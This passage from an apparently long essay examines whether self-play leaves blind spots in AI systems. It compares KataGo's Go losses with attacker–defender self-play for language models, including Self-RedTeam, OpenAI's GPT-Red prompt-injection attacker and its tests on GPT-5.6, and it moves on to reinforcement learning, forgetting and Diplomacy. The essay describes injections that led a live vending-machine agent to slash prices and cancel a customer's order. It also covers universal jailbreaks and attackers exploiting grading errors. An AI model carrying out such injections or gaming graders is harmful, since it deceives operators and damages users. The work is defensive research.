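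The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies were not at equilibrium.

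A defender that reached this equilibrium would have no blind spots that the judge could recognise, but Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach it. Idealised self-play also reaches an equilibrium in Go, and KataGo still lost. In the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt, but in training it sends only the prompts it has learned to write, so the defender is not penalised for unsafe responses it would give to other prompts.

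The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, although language models' responses are usually partly random. For a random defender, the same argument guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender scores exactly 0 on the attacker's usual prompts, and a good answer to some other prompt would score 1. The defender could answer that other prompt unsafely half of the time and the pair would still be at equilibrium, because the attacker would gain nothing by sending it.

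"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge, so a model can still give harmful responses at equilibrium if the judge accepts them. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had only learned to produce responses that WildGuard accepts. They trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the same model trained with WildGuard, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. The test wouldn't detect errors that both judges make.

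### Keeping the attacks varied

A defender learns only from the attacks it meets, so a narrow attacker limits training much as a proposer that keeps writing similar problems does. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker alone against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, even when it started from very different requests. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which weights each tactic by how often it was used, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

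The likely reason is that a tactic that beats a fixed defender keeps earning reward, so the attacker has no incentive to try others. If the defender is also training, it learns to counter the tactic, which then stops earning reward.

A learning defender did not guarantee variety, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all.

The researchers also trained the same starting model for about as long on a fixed set of attacks, which helps isolate the effect of self-play. In one test, the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful responses to 74% of disguised harmful requests from a public collection. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%. Self-play therefore left fewer failures on this test than training on fixed attacks, whereas a simple transfer of the Go result would predict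 more.

But the requests in that test did not adapt to the model. Self-RedTeam's models resisted three automated attack methods that do adapt better than their starting models did, but the most effective method still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down from 76%. The main results for these methods leave out the model trained on fixed attacks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from self-play.

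Self-play alone also cut that model's win rate on a test of ordinary helpfulness from 37% to 21%. Adding examples of helpful answers to the training restored the win rate, but the model then gave harmful responses to 37% of disguised requests, compared with 27% without those examples.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the method on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, which they say makes it the largest documented safety training run.

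GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, and many of its targets are agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal. An indirect injection reaches the agent through material it reads while working. A direct injection is an attempt in the user's own message to override the developer's instructions.

The team made most of the practice environments from ordinary tasks it already used to train production models. In each one, the attacker controls a small part of what the defender reads, such as the text of a single web page or email. The attacker therefore practices on tasks involving browsing, office work, coding and images, and the team can turn new training tasks into new environments.

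At the start of a round, the program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak simulated private data. The attacker can try drafts on the defender a limited number of times before it submits one. Programs and language models then check whether the attack is valid, for example whether it changes only the part that a real attacker could control. The attacker earns 0 for an invalid attack. If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its task at the point where it meets the attack. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. Training then updates both the attacker and the defender.

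In Go, the rules prevent an adversary from making an illegal move. GPT-Red's checks have to exclude invalid attacks in language, and they do so less reliably. Some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous instructions in the direct-injection tasks, so the checking program recorded a failure when the defender had done nothing clearly wrong. An attacker can therefore earn rewards by exploiting errors in the grading as well as weaknesses in the defender.

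### A population of defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. This seems to conflict with Self-RedTeam, where a single learning defender kept the attacks varied. But Self-RedTeam trained for only 200 steps, and its attacker had to rewrite a wide range of requests while preserving their meaning, which may have delayed or hidden a similar narrowing.

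Wallace and colleagues dealt with the problem by using many defenders, including some that were very robust to particular kinds of attack. If no single strategy works on all of them, the attacker gains by probing each defender for its own weaknesses. In one demonstration, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each attack that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight. Some attacks failed on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders.

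The team also examined whether the attacker forgot old skills as it learned new ones, which Irving and colleagues feared might happen in debate. It took attackers and defenders from different stages of one self-play run and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

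In another experiment, the team trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also try drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it trained against the attacker that learned. This supports self-play over frozen attackers, but the evaluation favoured self-play because most of the test attacks came from trained attackers of the same general kind.

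The finished GPT-Red also worked in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public competition in attacking agents through indirect injection, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

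### How GPT-5.6 did

GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI does not describe it as one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. OpenAI first trained GPT-Red against models no newer than GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already trained earlier production models on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

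| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| One class of direct injection | An attacker that specialised in this class | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Direct injections generally | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
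| Stored attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The most striking result, the rise from 5.2% to 95.9%, is for a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had already found. It shows that training can almost eliminate a known weakness, just as KataGo learned to resist the original ring attack. The rise may not be due entirely to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 is several releases older than GPT-5.6 and differs from it in many other ways.

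The first row is a harder test of whether the training generalises. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each area out of training, as well as all of agentic coding, in which an agent works on software. The failure rates of 11% to nearly 50% are worse than those in the other rows, but some of these attacks were chosen because they had often succeeded before. However, the training and test attacks all came from GPT-Red and may share patterns.

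In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so it wasn't limited to replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had not been updated since its training ended, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's output. The closest equivalent in Go would be to give the old adversary more search against the defended KataGo. This comparison slightly understates GPT-Red's flexibility, because it can change its approach between drafts far more freely than the Go adversary could.

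The perfect score is valuable because the human attacks came from a different source. However, the competitors wrote them in 2025 for earlier models, and a stored attack can't be adjusted when it fails.

Robustness would be less useful if the model gained it by refusing requests or avoiding tools. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and separate tests for excessive refusal raised no concerns, so the improvement probably comes from better resistance to hostile instructions.

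### The next attacker

None of these results comes from an adversary newly trained against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI's earlier models come closer to such a test.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with GPT-5.6, gives GPT-5.5 a perfect score (1.000) against known prompt injections through connected services such as email. OpenAI then trained GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 among its opponents, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's past models up to and including GPT-5.5.

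This is similar to what happened to the defended Go programs, but the perfect score covers only one kind of injection, and GPT-Red may have succeeded mainly with others. Wallace and colleagues also found that attacks from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so each round of defence probably made the models harder to attack.

GPT-5.6 may turn out differently from the earlier defences, because GPT-Red is much stronger than the attackers used to train them. OpenAI intends to keep training stronger attackers as its models improve, and calls this a "flywheel" for safety. Each new attacker can be used to test the previous defence. The most informative figure would be the success rate of GPT-Red's successor against GPT-5.6 exactly as released, after the successor has trained against it.

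To learn whether self-play itself leaves gaps, OpenAI would also need to run the same test on a second version of GPT-5.6 trained on the same number of attacks, but from people and frozen models.

### Tests from outside

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the results come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces less encouraging figures from a benchmark of indirect injections. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison appears to be by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

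These numbers don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of under 4%, because that figure is for single attempts. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will care more about the success rate over many attempts. The small difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results, which show steady gains from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 may have improved mostly against attacks that resemble GPT-Red's. But GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red, so comparing the two models is weak evidence of how much this kind of training helps in total.

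Resistance to jailbreaks changed less. On OpenAI's own jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, so this fits the idea that a defender improves most against the kinds of attack its attacker has trained on, though jailbreaks may instead be harder to prevent.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards against misuse for hacking in several rounds. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many forbidden requests), often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks had used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best jailbreak it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after further fixes.

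The institute had help that real attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also tested a whole system of safeguards, including filters that did not come from training against GPT-Red. So its findings are weak evidence about self-play, though they are strong evidence that testing with new attackers matters.

OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The company checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, commissioned internal and external tests, and attacked it with its latest automated red-teamers. Newer attackers test a model better than attackers it has already learned to resist, especially if the newer ones have trained against the finished model.

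### What the Go defences lacked

There are good reasons to expect GPT-5.6's defences to hold up better than KataGo's. In the Go arms race, each new network trained against a single adversary, and nearly every adversary attacked encircled groups. GPT-Red's training directly addressed this narrow coverage by requiring it to beat defenders with different weaknesses, across tasks as different as reading a calendar and repairing software.

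Some evidence also suggests that GPT-5.6 learned a more general rule than the Go networks, which had to learn slightly different rings almost one by one. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, including those in agentic coding, an area left out of its injection training. A language model can represent the idea that instructions in a web page or email have no authority over it, and that idea applies to attacks of any form. GPT-5.6 still fails against some attacks, so it does not apply the idea reliably.

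Self-play does not appear to have created these weaknesses either. People were using prompt injection against language models before developers began training models against GPT-Red or its precursors. GPT-5.1, which was not trained against such strong automated attackers, did far worse than GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests. In this setting, self-play has mostly exposed existing failures and removed many of them.

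The remaining risk lies in attacks that the whole population has missed, since an outsider needs only one that works. OpenAI's environments determine what the attacker can control and which goals it pursues, so adding defenders does not give the attacker practice outside those limits. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

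## Whether broad pretraining fills the gaps

The strongest reason to doubt that the blind spots of Go engines carry over to language models is that a language model can learn about a situation in pretraining even if that situation never comes up in self-play. KataGo started with random moves and trained only on situations that self-play produced. The models that GPT-Red attacks were trained on a vast body of human text before they encountered their first injection.

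Self-play also seems to change a language model less than it changed KataGo, which learned all its concepts by playing itself, including its faulty rule for counting liberties. A language model already has working concepts when self-play begins, and further training mostly adjusts how it uses them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, draw a similar contrast with Go. A language model has far more possible answers than Go has moves, so a model that started from nothing would almost never produce one that earned a reward. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to be rewarded, but it also means that the model practises mostly on the kinds of answer it already gives.

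Self-play trains only on what the model samples, so it can't reward knowledge that never shows up in the samples. This is half of the reply to the argument that broad pretraining fills the gaps.

Training on a topic doesn't guarantee that a model's grasp of it will hold under attack. KataGo's developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' newer attacks to its training data, but the researchers still beat it with a larger ring. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified signals inside KataGo that changed in much the same way when Wang's team broke a ring as when the network trained against the attack. Such training seems to have changed the relevant part of the network without teaching it a rule that covers every ring.

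Human text may fill these gaps better than extra positions, because it contains explanations as well as examples. A Go book can include the rule that each liberty counts once, however the stones are arranged. But the model still has to apply that rule when an opponent has chosen the position to confuse it.

### What training does to a rare answer

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages over the answers the new model gives. Training aims for the highest value of

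average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of change. If the model could choose the probability of every answer to a question freely, the best solution would be

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1, and the scaled results are the target. Training maximises a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the target. This divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two match, so the target is the best solution.

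Suppose a question has one right answer with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the right answer's old probability by exp(5), or about 148, and leaves the wrong answer's unchanged. If the right answer began at 0.001, the values become 0.148 and 0.999, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives the right answer a probability of about 0.13. If it began at 0.000001, its probability rises only to about 0.00015. The model then needs about 8 attempts on average to find the right answer in the first case and about 6,700 in the second.

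In practice, the penalty is often much weaker. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training methods, and separately tested a coefficient (β) of 0.001. At that value, the formula would make almost any right answer nearly certain, because the multiplier would be exp(1000).

Training doesn't get that far, because the model first has to produce the right answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show the difficulty in GRPO, a common training method. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group:

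advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A right answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up in about one in 125 groups of eight, and one with a probability of 0.000001 in about one in 125,000.

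The advantages are also 0 if all eight answers are right, whichever method produced them, so a brittle concept can survive even when pretraining has supplied a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses a shortcut in 90% of its attempts at one type of problem and a careful method in the other 10%. The careful method always works, but the shortcut fails on 1% of the training problems, and the model can't tell in advance which ones. The average rewards differ by only 0.01. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the careful method's weight relative to the shortcut's by exp(0.05), or about 1.05, so its share rises from 10% to about 10.5%. An adversary that supplied only problems on which the shortcut fails would still beat the model about nine times in ten.

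A blind spot usually lies in inputs that don't appear in training. The model gets no reward or penalty for its answers to those inputs, so the formula, which covers only answers to training inputs, doesn't predict them. Because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, training on one kind of question can improve, damage or barely affect the answers to another, and only experiments can show which happens.

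### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a model trained by self-play should inherit most of its blind spots from pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested whether it does more by comparing how models performed on maths, coding and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved within *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. With one attempt, it measures reliability. With hundreds, it roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

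The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with 2,000 competition problems for training and another 821 held out.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
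|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of breadth is small compared with the gain in reliability, and it depends on the method and the length of training. These figures are for GRPO, but three of the six methods the team compared solved slightly more held-out problems in 256 attempts than the starting model did.

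The penalty formula can't explain the loss on the training problems, because it never lowers the probability of a right answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that training makes the model's samples less varied, so some rare correct solutions disappear. This is probably only part of the explanation, because when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model with many attempts. Adding the penalty left reliability about the same but greatly reduced the number of problems solved within 128 attempts.

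The 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of coding problems, another model could no longer solve four after training, but could solve one new one.

These lost problems are the closest thing in the study to gaps that reinforcement learning created. But the starting models may have solved them only a few times in hundreds of attempts, too rarely to count as a dependable ability. The team also did not test whether the problems belong to a type that an adversary could target.

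Cai and colleagues found much the same for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across three maths benchmarks and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this whole process three times.

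The new abilities therefore appeared after help from outside the loop. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than the model it started from, however many attempts the two were given. A system like Absolute Zero has no such teacher. However, Cai and colleagues cite more favourable results for reinforcement learning without a teacher, from studies that trained for longer or measured the reasoning as well as the answer.

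Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which tokens (words or parts of words) account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the starting model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

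This is good evidence that training can leave most of a model's token choices unchanged, but the few it changes have large effects. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the starting model's 3,248, because each replaced token influences the tokens after it.

Training seems to have added choices at a few points that the starting model would seldom have made. A stronger preference for answers the starting model already favoured doesn't alone explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce that preference directly, with a sampling method that raises the starting model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power. On the 2024 problems, this method scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model.

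With 256 attempts at each problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid samples from the starting model wherever the two models share a first choice, so the trained model probably lost some of its breadth at those points.

None of these experiments used self-play. The problems came from existing collections, and the rewards came from exact checks. If a model trained on problems it writes itself also loses breadth, the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than self-play.

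### How much training overwrites

Training could also create a blind spot by damaging an ability gained in pretraining. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured such damage, known as forgetting, in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. The reinforcement learning included no penalty for departing from the original model.

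The team trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task only with a drop in the benchmark scores, and the drop was largest when the new task was maths.

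The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in an image-recognition experiment small enough to repeat many times, and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it trains on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with four methods. Two trained on the model's own answers and caused little forgetting, although only one of them also learned from wrong answers. The other two used outside answers and caused more forgetting. In the image experiment, they also constructed the set of correct labels closest to what the starting model already tended to output. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

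They also prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always earn the reward. This suggests that training will tend to preserve skills that self-play doesn't practise. But it can also preserve a shortcut from pretraining, as long as the shortcut works on every training case.

A more literal argument that reinforcement learning changes little comes from earlier work, which found that it alters only a small part of a model's weights. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this effect to rounding. The models stored their weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to record many small updates. With a 32-bit format, performance was identical, but no weights stayed unchanged. The number of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that the model has kept its abilities.

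The results on forgetting come from average benchmark scores, not from attacks. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

Self-play can do more damage than these experiments suggest. One model lost much of its helpfulness under Self-RedTeam, and R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model lost almost all of its early gain in maths, although both learned from their own outputs.

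### Gaps that pretraining leaves

The pretraining argument also assumes that a model will act well if it predicts human behaviour well. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and every other sequence loses. A model learns to predict players who choose at random. Of these players, 1 in 8 choose three diamonds and win, while 2 in 8 start with a heart and win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. When asked to act like a winner, the model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although three diamonds would guarantee a win.

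The model correctly predicts how the random players behave, but when it plays, it wrongly treats its own later choices as random too. When it acts like a winner and starts with a diamond, it always plays the other two. Retraining it on its own games fixes this. Half of the winning games now start with a diamond, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this share to two-thirds, then four-fifths, and it keeps rising towards 1.

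A second failure arises when the people in the data used information that the model doesn't have. Suppose an expert trader always buys before a price rises and sells before it falls, using information that isn't in the data. The model learns that both actions lead to a profit. When it imitates the trader, it picks one at random and still predicts a profit, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew.

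Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions corrects both failures in their simplified setting, and they confirm the improvement in small experiments. More human data of the same kind would not help, because the models already predict that data correctly. Training on a model's own behaviour can therefore fill gaps that pretraining leaves, although it can also create new ones.

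### The missing test in Go

Researchers could test the pretraining argument directly by running the encircled-group attack on a Go network that learned from human games, or on a language model that plays Go. No such test seems to have been published, although one may exist. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the other programs that Wang and colleagues attacked, both learned by self-play.

It is hard to predict how a network trained only on human games would handle rings. Large rings in serious danger are rare in human games too, so the network might learn the same faulty rule. That would suggest the problem is narrow coverage in the training games, whether people or a program played them. If the network handled rings correctly, human games would have provided something that self-play did not.

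A program that learned from human games before playing against itself would be a closer match for a language model. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, was trained this way. Researchers could train one such program and another by self-play alone, with the same architecture and to the same strength, and then train a new adversary against each.

A language model might play Go so badly that we would learn little from its losing to the attack. A fairer test, which Wang and colleagues used on KataGo, would compare the model's evaluations before and after changing one stone to break the ring without affecting the best moves. If the model could explain that each liberty counts once, but its evaluation changed sharply when the ring was broken, it would not be applying the rule reliably.

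### Two models with no outside data

The opposite extreme is a language model with no pretraining on human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built one in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner trains to predict each next byte of their output. The programming language can express any computable process, so the programs can in principle produce any computable pattern.

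Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences the learner found hard to predict. They rejected this because a program can make any sequence harder to predict by adding random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. Their final reward favours sequences that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently moved. A sequence the learner has mastered produces almost no push, while random bytes push in unrelated directions.

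The models have fewer than 25 million parameters and never train on natural data, but the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and DNA as the researchers used more compute for self-play. The researchers chose training settings using prediction scores on text and DNA, so some information about natural data did influence training.

The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. For instance, it learned to reverse strings with almost 100% accuracy. When self-play came before ordinary training, a model needed fewer bytes of natural data to finish learning. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million.

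Self-play produced a wider range of useful patterns than random sampling. The researchers drew 164 million programs at random and found none that produced the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The self-play generator had found one by its 512th round, whereas random sampling would be expected to need more than 53,000. Random sampling gives every program some chance of appearing, but that chance can be far too small in practice. Pretraining has the same limitation when it leaves a right answer with a probability of one in a million.

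The design also encourages variety by altering successful programs, bringing back old ones and penalising the generator for moving away from its starting distribution. That distribution covers every program, so the penalty favours a broad range of programs. In a pretrained proposer, the same kind of penalty would favour the range of problems the model already writes, which may be narrow.

Cowsik and colleagues measured prediction and learning from examples, but did not test for blind spots, which can remain even as average error falls. The attack suggested earlier for solvers that write their own problems could also be used to test this learner, by rewarding a new generator for predictable sequences that the learner gets wrong.

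The study also distinguishes two things a model can learn from human text. One is information about the particular world that produced the text, such as names and events, which self-play can't supply. The other is general structure, such as copying and recursion, which these small models learned to some extent without any text. KataGo's mistake concerns general structure, since the rules of Go determine how many liberties a ring has and the program needed no outside facts to count them correctly.

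## Open-ended language and games without a fixed winner

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. Most conversations have no such rules and allow far more moves. Both differences affect whether self-play leaves gaps in a language model.

### How many moves each game allows

A Go board has 361 points, so a player has at most 362 possible moves, including a pass. A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible 20-token messages, each roughly a sentence long, is

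100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

There are at most 362²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵¹, possible sequences of twenty moves in Go. A self-play system that tried a billion new messages every second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸, a negligible share of the total.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of these messages are gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sensible messages. Go is also far too large for any program to cover. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², and KataGo became superhuman after seeing almost none of them. So the size of a game doesn't by itself predict blind spots. They arise when what a model learned in training fails in situations it hasn't seen, as happened with rings in Go. A larger game leaves more room for such failures, and an attacker can send gibberish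 as well as sensible messages.

But the larger choice of moves also gives a language model more ways to avoid a mistake. KataGo has to answer a strange position with another move, while a language model can point out that a request looks odd, ask what the user meant, or decline to answer.

A model will only learn to admit that it doesn't know, or to ask for help, if training rewards it for doing so. Absolute Zero's solver loses reward for anything but a correct answer, so it never gains by admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −9, and a request for help 0. A model with a chance *p* of being right would average *p* − 9(1 − *p*) by answering, so it should ask for help whenever *p* is below 0.9. This only protects a model that can detect that something is wrong, so it would not have saved KataGo, which estimated a high chance of winning while it was losing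 its ring.

### What self-play aims at

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play has a clear target, the Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. KataGo's losses show that a strong program can still be far from this target.

When players have to cooperate, there may be no single strategy that works best with every partner. Suppose two people must meet at a station with a north and a south entrance and can't contact each other. Each scores 1 if they choose the same entrance and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a program may learn to go north, while another pair learns to go south. Both pairs score perfectly and are at a Nash equilibrium, but a player from one pair scores 0 with a player from the other. More self-play wouldn't help, because each pair already has the highest possible score.

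In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example. A program that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Debate is zero-sum, like Go, but most uses of a language model require some cooperation with the user.

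A clash of conventions is usually easier to find than a blind spot, because an ordinary partner will encounter it without looking for it. But clashing conventions and narrow coverage have a similar cause, which is that a copy of the model rarely behaves as an outsider would.

### Diplomacy with machines and with people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They all write orders for their units at the same time, and they usually need each other's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn.

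In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first.

The team then froze DORA and trained new programs to beat it. The best of these exploiters won 90.5% of games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

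Diplomacy is a second game in which a newly trained exploiter beat a superhuman self-play program, DORA, but the result is weaker evidence of a blind spot than KataGo's losses. The exploiter started from DORA's own networks, so it may have been a strong player itself. Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that a fixed opponent is easier to exploit when both sides move at once. To be safe against every opponent, a player has to keep its moves unpredictable, while an exploiter only has to find good replies to the moves one opponent tends to make.

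The full game showed the problem of conventions. If all seven players are equally good, each scores 14.3% on average. One copy of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games, scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. But DORA scored a below-average 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, whose habits were more human. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting point also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

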